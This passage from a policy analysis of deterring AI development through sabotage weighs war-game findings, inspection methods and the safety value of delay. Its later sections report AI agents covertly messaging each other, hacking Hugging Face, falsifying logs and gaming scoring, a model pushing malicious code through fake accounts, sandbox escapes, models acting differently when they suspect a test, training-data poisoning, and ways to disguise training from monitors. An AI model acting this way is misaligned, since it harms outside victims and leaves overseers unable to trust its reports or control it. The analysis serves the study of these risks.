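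This coverage is evidence only about delay and relocation, since none of it discusses whether anyone tested AI systems less thoroughly because of the attacks. Amazon's damaged facilities ran banking, payments, food delivery and other online services, and the reports do not mention any leading AI model in training there.

### Exercises with human players

Exercises can show decisions that governments have not yet had to make. In *Intelligence Rising*, players representing the United States, China and technology companies try to develop radically transformative AI. It is the longest-running series of exercises on AI races whose organisers have published their findings. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. An interviewer asked the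 three senior facilitators what they had seen.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session of the game in Paris, played by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator warned that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies in the game tended to emphasise safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. This is the closest these exercises come to evidence on how much care players took, but it rests on the facilitators' recollection rather than a count of what players spent. The facilitators attribute the behaviour to the race between companies, so players might have neglected safety just as much if nobody had been able to sabotage anyone.

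Cyberattacks were widespread in the games, and theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most frequent events. Disruptions to chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Players who were losing a race often used military action to prevent the winner from deploying its system. This fits MAIM's descriptive claim that states will attack when a rival comes close to dominance. It also suggests that the expectation of an attack did not deter the winner from getting that far.

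In the games, however, several teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors take the fewest precautions when the race is this close. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals, which players usually achieved only when governments stepped in. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. After four years, the facilitators were much more worried that a race would lead to direct military conflict.

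Abecassis describes a similar pattern in two exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. He calls this a stable dynamic, but acknowledges that he has seen only a limited number of games. This outcome differs from both the standoff that MAIM's supporters want and the uncontrolled escalation that some critics expect. He does not report what happened to safety spending.

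RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one set of these exercises, the Two Moonshots scenario, which tested the decision from the side of the government that has to respond. Participants disagreed about how strongly the US government should react to the development of AGI, depending on how much time they thought it had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would require the government to bypass its usual procedures.

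This suggests that haste could affect the saboteur as well as the target. Officials who skip the usual checks have less time to find out whether a rival's project is dangerous. It also suggests that people's beliefs about AGI affect their choices at least as much as their rival's behaviour does, so the same threat might provoke some leaders and restrain others.

These games are limited evidence of how governments would act. According to an article in War on the Rocks, players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure, and games encourage people to act when real leaders would often do nothing. Players have a few hours to fill and don't have to answer to voters, generals or families, so they may use sabotage more freely than governments would and worry less about retaliation.

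The organisers' assumptions also matter. Someone has to decide how much an attack slows a project, and in Paris it was the moderator who announced that an export ban had made an invasion more likely. If the rules let cyberattacks delay a team by at most a few months, players can never halt development through sabotage. Likewise, players will learn to skip careful safety work if it uses up a turn and brings no visible reward.

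## Whether a rival can tell a dangerous AI project from a safe one

If a state sabotages only reckless AI projects, rival developers have a reason to be careful. If it sabotages any project that looks large or advanced, being careful doesn't protect developers, and their best defence is to hide the project and finish quickly. The threat of sabotage can therefore lower or raise the risk from each AI system, depending on how well the state can see what its rival is doing.

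### How accurate saboteurs need to be

Real saboteurs would sometimes attack careful projects, because some of their information would be wrong. Take the earlier example of a project that needs six months with full testing and three without. Suppose saboteurs have a 10% chance each month of stopping a project that skips testing, and a 5% chance of stopping a careful one by mistake. Either project then has about a 73% chance of finishing. If mistakes are more common than that, testing makes the project less likely to finish. A project that takes twice as long because of its precautions must face roughly half the monthly risk of being stopped to have the same chance of finishing.

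Saboteurs must make fewer mistakes if reckless projects can hide. If a reckless project could hide well enough to cut its monthly risk of being sabotaged to 4%, saboteurs would have to keep the monthly chance of mistakenly attacking a safe project below about 2% for projects to have any reason to test.

Sabotage threats could give developers a strong reason to be careful even if most attacks hit harmless projects. Suppose that one of 20 large projects is dangerous, and that a state's spies have an 80% chance of flagging it and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others. Careful work would cut a developer's chance of being flagged from 80% to 10%. But on average the spies would flag 1.9 harmless projects and 0.8 dangerous ones, so about 70% of their warnings would be false. Each attack on a harmless project would risk war without preventing a catastrophe.

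What the state treats as a sign of danger also matters. The effects in this table are inferences about a developer who wants to avoid an attack.

| What sets off sabotage | How a developer could avoid it | Likely effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems running research without people | Keep people in charge of the research | Encourages care, if outsiders can see who is in charge |
| A very large data centre | Spread the work over smaller sites | No direct effect, but encourages concealment |
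| Impressive results | Keep the results secret | Discourages publication and outside testing |
| Rumours of a breakthrough | Finish before the rumours spread | Encourages haste |

### Why outsiders may misjudge a project

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM requires better information than China and the United States are likely to have about each other. Foreign governments can most easily track chips, data centres and computing power, but these are unreliable measures of progress because better algorithms or ways of learning from data may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

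Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, perhaps too quickly for spies to make sense of it. At least a dozen American laboratories are building leading models, some at several sites, so a foreign intelligence service has a great deal to watch. Spying can also provoke a rival, because information about how close a project is to superintelligence could also help the spy's country get there first.

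A government could mistake a safe project for a dangerous one, or overlook a dangerous one. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and think it is rushing to build superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new model design and fail to respond. A government that fears missing something may attack early, and its rival, foreseeing this, may attack even earlier.

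The two countries would make these mistakes at different rates. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate, because their security is lax and China's government has more freedom to monitor people inside its own country. But leading Chinese companies publish many of their models.

Most of Arnold's argument is about how close a rival is to superintelligence. To encourage careful methods, a state also needs to know how the rival does its research. The DeepSeek case is weak evidence about whether states can learn this, because R1 was surprising for its low cost, not because DeepSeek had secretly automated its research. But the case does suggest that a state would be relying on poor estimates if it based its threat on a rival's general progress.

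In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps explains why AI is harder to judge than nuclear weapons. Outsiders could count missiles, but most signs of AI progress are in datasets, private code and private computer clusters. Kreps thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a fast race in which states could follow each other's progress might be safer than a slow, secret one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see both commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to set military systems apart, such as distinct hardware. This might protect ordinary services from mistaken attacks, but it would not help a rival tell a careful superintelligence project from a reckless one, since either could be civilian.

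### A red line with no clear edge

MAIM's main red line, fully autonomous AI research, is at least a method rather than a level of progress, but Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, doubts that outsiders could tell when a project had crossed it. AI systems improve at many things at once, so a company that tries to build a better programmer will probably also build a better AI researcher. Developers cannot accurately predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task such as finding software flaws, and its abilities may grow after training when engineers give it new tools. A rival could also advance by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

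By 2026 leading companies had already taken many steps toward automating AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for August, when its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. A model leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit its work. If the share Claude led rose to 50% and then to 90%, the research would still not be fully autonomous, but people might have lost much of their ability to direct it.

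A more precise red line might not help. Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it, and one said that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to guard against.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several measures to use together, because none is good enough alone. They suggest that outsiders start by estimating how companies divide their computing power and how many researchers they employ. Measures that show more directly how careful a company is, such as how often its AI systems make high-stakes decisions and what they have permission to do, require the company's internal records. A rival can therefore learn about a project's size more easily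 than about its precautions.

This strengthens Abecassis's argument that MAIM is circular, since a state would need inspections to justify the threat that is supposed to make its rival accept inspections. Until it has them, the state can threaten only the projects it can detect, and a large, careful project is easier to detect than a small, reckless one.

### What the replies establish

In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks describes the red line as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research, and says this would be "discernible". This is the reply to critics most relevant to selective targeting, because it implies that outsiders could recognise the method they want to deter. It is more convincing about the number of systems than about what they are doing. Thousands of AI systems doing research may look much like thousands answering customers' questions, since both need a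 large data centre. A satellite could not tell them apart, but a well-placed employee or someone who had stolen the company's messages could.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years, but this mainly addresses whether deterrence can work at all. That time would make the threat more selective only if the rival used it to investigate.

Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of ambiguous red lines has a similar limit. They compare a vague threat to laws that require people to act in a "reasonable" way, which influence behaviour without an exact rule. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work. A vague threat might frighten a government away from ambitious AI research in general, but a developer choosing between two methods needs to know which one would provoke an attack. The comparison also leaves out the courts, which hear both sides and build a public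 record of what counts as reasonable. Saboteurs would act before any harm had occurred and might never explain themselves.

Talks would do more for careful developers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to explain over time how they would respond to particular developments, and a state could use these discussions to say which methods it would leave alone. They say that if talks failed, early escalation would show a rival that it had crossed a line. A covert attack would communicate this poorly, because engineers whose training run fails may not know whether it was sabotaged or, if it was, whether the saboteurs objected to its size, method or success. A state that has explained what it will tolerate would also still need another way to find out what a developer is doing.

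### What OpenAI knew about its own agents

A foreign state is unlikely to understand a project better than the people running it. An incident in July 2026 showed how little those people may know. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an account by outside evaluators, describes what followed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible exercises, and they seem to have been looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring.

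OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents began leaving each other notes |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken control of the software store, and shut it down |
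| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |

In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face a week after the break-in, when it found stolen login details that Hugging Face had already replaced.

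Even investigators inside OpenAI had trouble establishing what the AI agents had done. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days there and obtained about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much to read, so they relied on AI systems to analyse it. The model they used was one of the two involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records, and most records had small gaps. The investigators also could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

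A foreign intelligence service would probably have known even less. It might have noticed the break-in and traced it to OpenAI, but it would have struggled to tell whether the company had ordered the attack or had lost control of its agents during a test.

The incident also suggests how sabotage threats could discourage safety work. OpenAI runs these tests to measure dangerous abilities before it releases a model. If alarming behaviour in a test could provoke an attack, developers would have a reason to stop looking for it or to hide it. METR's investigators worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and fear of sabotage could discourage them much more.

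Finding out whether people still direct a company's research is easier than working out why 700 agents joined an attack, because many employees would know who directs the research. But employees may know less than they once did. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and says that colleagues increasingly depend on AI models "even to perceive the world". A spy who recruited such a researcher might learn only what the models had reported.

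### What inspectors can measure

Large data centres are fairly easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, located 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Governments with spies could find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden sites will fail before other controls do.

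It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a rival cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by a site's power use alone. Finer measurements can reveal the difference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia chip while it trained AI models, ran finished ones or did unrelated work. From five-second recordings, their software told these activities apart 97% of the time.

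In a further test, four ways of disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not encountered that disguise before. The fourth hid small updates to a model among ordinary use, and the software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. An extra check raised this to at least 98%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a way to detect hidden training from the electric current a chip draws. Inspectors record the current while the chip does permitted work, then look for anything different, so they don't have to anticipate each disguise. In a test on one chip, the method caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, an operator who secretly trains a model during the original recording can make the monitor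 treat training as normal. The monitor may then miss hidden training without giving any sign of a problem. The test also covered only one chip, while a leading project has tens or hundreds of thousands.

Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving the building. Inspectors could later choose fingerprints at random and have the operator send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing this. The device would make it very hard to send out the results of secret work, but it would not directly prevent the work itself. It may therefore do little to stop AI systems from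 being used to build better ones in a recursive loop, since the improved systems could stay in the data centre.

These methods can help show whether a chip is training a model, or whether an operator has declared all its work. But MAIM's red line depends on whether people or AI systems direct the research. A careful project led by people and a recursion led by AI would both train and run models, so their chips might look much the same to an inspector.

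Bodkin and colleagues designed the closest thing to a direct test, a "comprehension audit" for companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of a company's research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people couldn't, the company would have to stop developing that work, and hold back any release that depended on it, until they could. A similar audit could help show a rival state that people still understood a project.

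Checking whether a project is safe would require giving foreign inspectors extensive access to its secrets. A careful developer might accept this if it offered protection from sabotage, while one that had handed its research over to AI systems would have strong reason to refuse. But a careful developer might also refuse, because the inspectors could steal its methods or learn where an attack would do the most damage.

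## Whether delay makes AI systems safer and tampering makes them less safe

If sabotage threats delay an AI system but leave it just as dangerous, they mostly postpone the risk. Even developers, who can run any test they like on their own models, find it hard to tell whether a few more months of work have made a model safer. Recent tests of Anthropic's models give some evidence of what safety work can achieve in a short time and how hard its effects are to measure.

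### Better results from models that suspect a test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in nine of 43 test runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

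Newer models do much better in tests for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

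A second result makes this improvement harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this problem to people behaving differently in psychology experiments when they know they are being studied. A model might behave well in a test because developers would otherwise retrain it or refuse to release it.

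Suppose a model recognises 96% of scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. It could misbehave in 78% of the remaining scenarios and still misbehave in only about 3.1% of all scenarios. The real figures come from different tests, so they cannot be combined to estimate how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A model may also consider that it is in a test without acting differently. But the example shows why a low rate of bad behaviour is weak evidence of safety when the model nearly always suspects a test.

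Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they act differently when they suspect a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a belief that the situation was a test affected a substantive choice in 43% of the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this belief changes the model's behaviour, or whether the change is for better or worse.

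Although a model that suspects an alignment test may become more careful, it may become more reckless if it thinks its victims are imaginary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers recreated the July incident and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

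Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. On that view, the 39% figure is still strong evidence against Mythos 5, while the 3.1% figure is weaker evidence in favour of Mythos 5.2. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or they recognise tests.

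Records of ordinary use avoid some of this difficulty. Anthropic says its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or starting helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model did this to finish users' tasks and did not seem to have a goal of its own. This evidence is more reassuring than a sandbox test, but it depends on the monitors noticing bad behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that help monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

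Even a real fall in misbehaviour may not reduce the danger by the same proportion, because a more capable system could do more damage each time it breaks its rules. Mythos 5.2 is a better hacker than its predecessors. Pogorelec reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

These results also come from a period when Anthropic was building stronger models as fast as it was making them safer. They suggest that a few months of work can change how a model behaves in tests, but they do not show what the company would have achieved by spending those months on safety alone.

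### The case that time helps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a delay would now be very valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these failures directly.

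Delay could give developers time to improve their tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, when the testing organisation Apollo Research examined early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the model recognised tests so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A developer with a deadline might skip those experiments.

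The evidence of progress is clearer for misuse, which is a different problem from misalignment. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways to get round a model's safety rules. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Companies made this progress while competing with each other, so safety work can succeed during a race, though perhaps more slowly than during a pause.

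In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would slow the use of AI to build better AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. Testers and safety researchers would have that time to examine the model.

Anthropic also took two smaller steps on its own. It promised to try a 14-day wait, and it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

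### How progress can use up the time

Amodei's argument also suggests that a delay can come too early. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to show the failures that worry people now. Studying those models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If safety researchers need strong models to study, a threat that halts AI progress while models are weak may give them extra years in which they learn little about superintelligence.

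This is a problem for Abecassis's proposal to attach threats to an early stage of AI development, since researchers would have weaker models to study. The problem is less serious today than it would have been in 2023, because a halt now would leave researchers with models that already misbehave in informative ways, provided they could still experiment on them.

A delay can also be shorter than it looks, because other work continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the effect of waiting periods. His figures are medians of a wide range of outcomes. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

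| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the best model that has already passed its waiting period, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days in Lifland's model, because the company postponed one stage of development while its other research continued. Lifland thinks this figure is a slight underestimate.

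Sabotage that ruined six weeks of pre-training might likewise delay a company's progress to superintelligence by much less than six weeks, because its researchers could keep improving their methods. The company would probably lose more than in a planned postponement, since the ruined run would already have used computing power. Attacks that stopped research throughout the company would cause a longer delay.

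The safety gained from a delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger. In the earlier example of a builder that expects sabotage, safety work halved the risk about every seven months. At that rate, 126 extra days would cut the risk by about a third, and two years would cut it by about nine-tenths. If safety work were five times slower, the reductions would be about 8% and 38%. Nobody has measured the real rate, and it may fall as AI systems become harder to understand.

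Lifland is more pessimistic than Amodei. He does not think people are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI, and he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not lead China by that much, so he thinks the delay would probably require an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly doubts that good practice and moderate caution would be enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate.

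Faster capability research also makes each month of delay less useful. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR estimates that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Safety researchers would have to speed up by the same factor to keep pace. There are signs that they are not doing so everywhere. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some dangers now appear while a model is still in development.

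### Planned pauses and delays caused by attacks

Most of the evidence about what delay can achieve comes from organisations that chose how to use the time. After the July incident, AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests and said that before restarting them it would tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they ran and reconsider how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made these changes about eight weeks after it announced the incident, and could resume most of its work.

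In the incident METR investigated, by contrast, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests only two days after shutting down its compromised software store. AISI is a public body with no product to sell, so it could stop more easily than a company in a race. A company that expected a foreign government to attack again would have even more reason to restart quickly.

An attack would probably also change how staff spend the delay, although the evidence for this is indirect. Suppose a company has 100 technical staff, 20 of whom work on safety. A planned six-month pause in capability research gives it at least 120 person-months of safety work, and 600 if everyone moves to safety. If the company instead spends six months recovering from an attack, and half of the safety staff have to help with repairs, it gets 60. The planned pause therefore produces two to ten times as much safety work.

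An attack that disables a data centre could also interrupt safety experiments, because researchers need chips to run strong models. Managers who suspect an insider may restrict who can see the model, question foreign staff and stop sharing results. By contrast, a planned pause leaves people and equipment in place, and the company can decide in advance what must improve before work resumes.

Part of the delay after an attack would still be useful for safety. Anthropic chose to spend some of its six-week delay on protecting model weights, and a company recovering from sabotage would probably do similar work. Better security would make it harder for criminals or reckless governments to steal a dangerous model, but it would not help researchers determine whether the model was aligned.

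A sabotage threat that works without an attack could produce something closer to a planned pause. The threatened state would choose when to stop, and its researchers could keep studying their existing models. MAIM's supporters hope for this outcome, and it would improve safety more than repeated attacks that caused the same delay, but only if the state wanted the extra safety. A government that stopped only because it feared an attack might spend the time hardening its data centres or preparing to restart.

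### Tampering as a cause of misalignment

Besides delaying a project, a saboteur who secretly interfered with training might leave a system that works well but is misaligned. The close monitoring that Abecassis describes should catch tampering that makes a model less capable, but it is less likely to catch tampering that affects only how the model behaves in rare situations.

Research on small models shows that tampering with training data can make a model less safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that corrupted data can leave small models with hidden faults.

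A foreign state might be able to do the same to a leading model, but this is conjecture. The saboteur would need access to a closely guarded project, and later training might remove the fault. Leading developers also test their models far more than researchers test a small experimental one. But they use more data than people can read, and their tests have the weakness described above. If a model recognises nearly every test, developers may be unable to tell whether tampering has changed its behaviour outside them.

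Developers also use AI systems to build and check other AI systems, which might allow a fault to spread. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had models help debug the software used to test those same models. The institute warns that a misaligned model could sabotage the tests. A model misaligned by tampering could do the same, and in an intelligence recursion, where AI systems develop their own successors, it might pass the fault on. No experiment on a leading model has yet shown this whole sequence.

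A state that feared an AI catastrophe would have little reason to make a rival's superintelligence misaligned on purpose, since that would endanger the state too. The greater risk is probably that it would do so by accident. Saboteurs who wanted only to slow a project down might not know which version of a model the developers would finally use, or what else their changes had affected. They could not easily warn the developers without revealing the operation.

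Suspicion of tampering could itself cause developers to miss their own mistakes. When a model behaves badly in a test, they would normally look for a fault in their methods. If they expected sabotage, they might instead blame a foreign state, return to an earlier version and repeat the mistake. They might also spend months searching for tampering that never happened. But suspicion could also improve safety, because a team that trusted none of its models might test them more thoroughly and refuse to let them work unsupervised, if it had the time.

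Even a small chance of undetected tampering could offset part of the benefit of sabotage. Suppose a system has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, and tampering has a 10% chance of leaving a hidden fault that doubles this risk. The average risk rises to 22%, so sabotage lowers total risk only if it makes the project more than about 9% less likely to finish.

This problem affects the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder most, since they include secretly degrading training runs. Developers who never discover the tampering may finish the model and use it, whereas they would know to start again if an attack had visibly destroyed the run.
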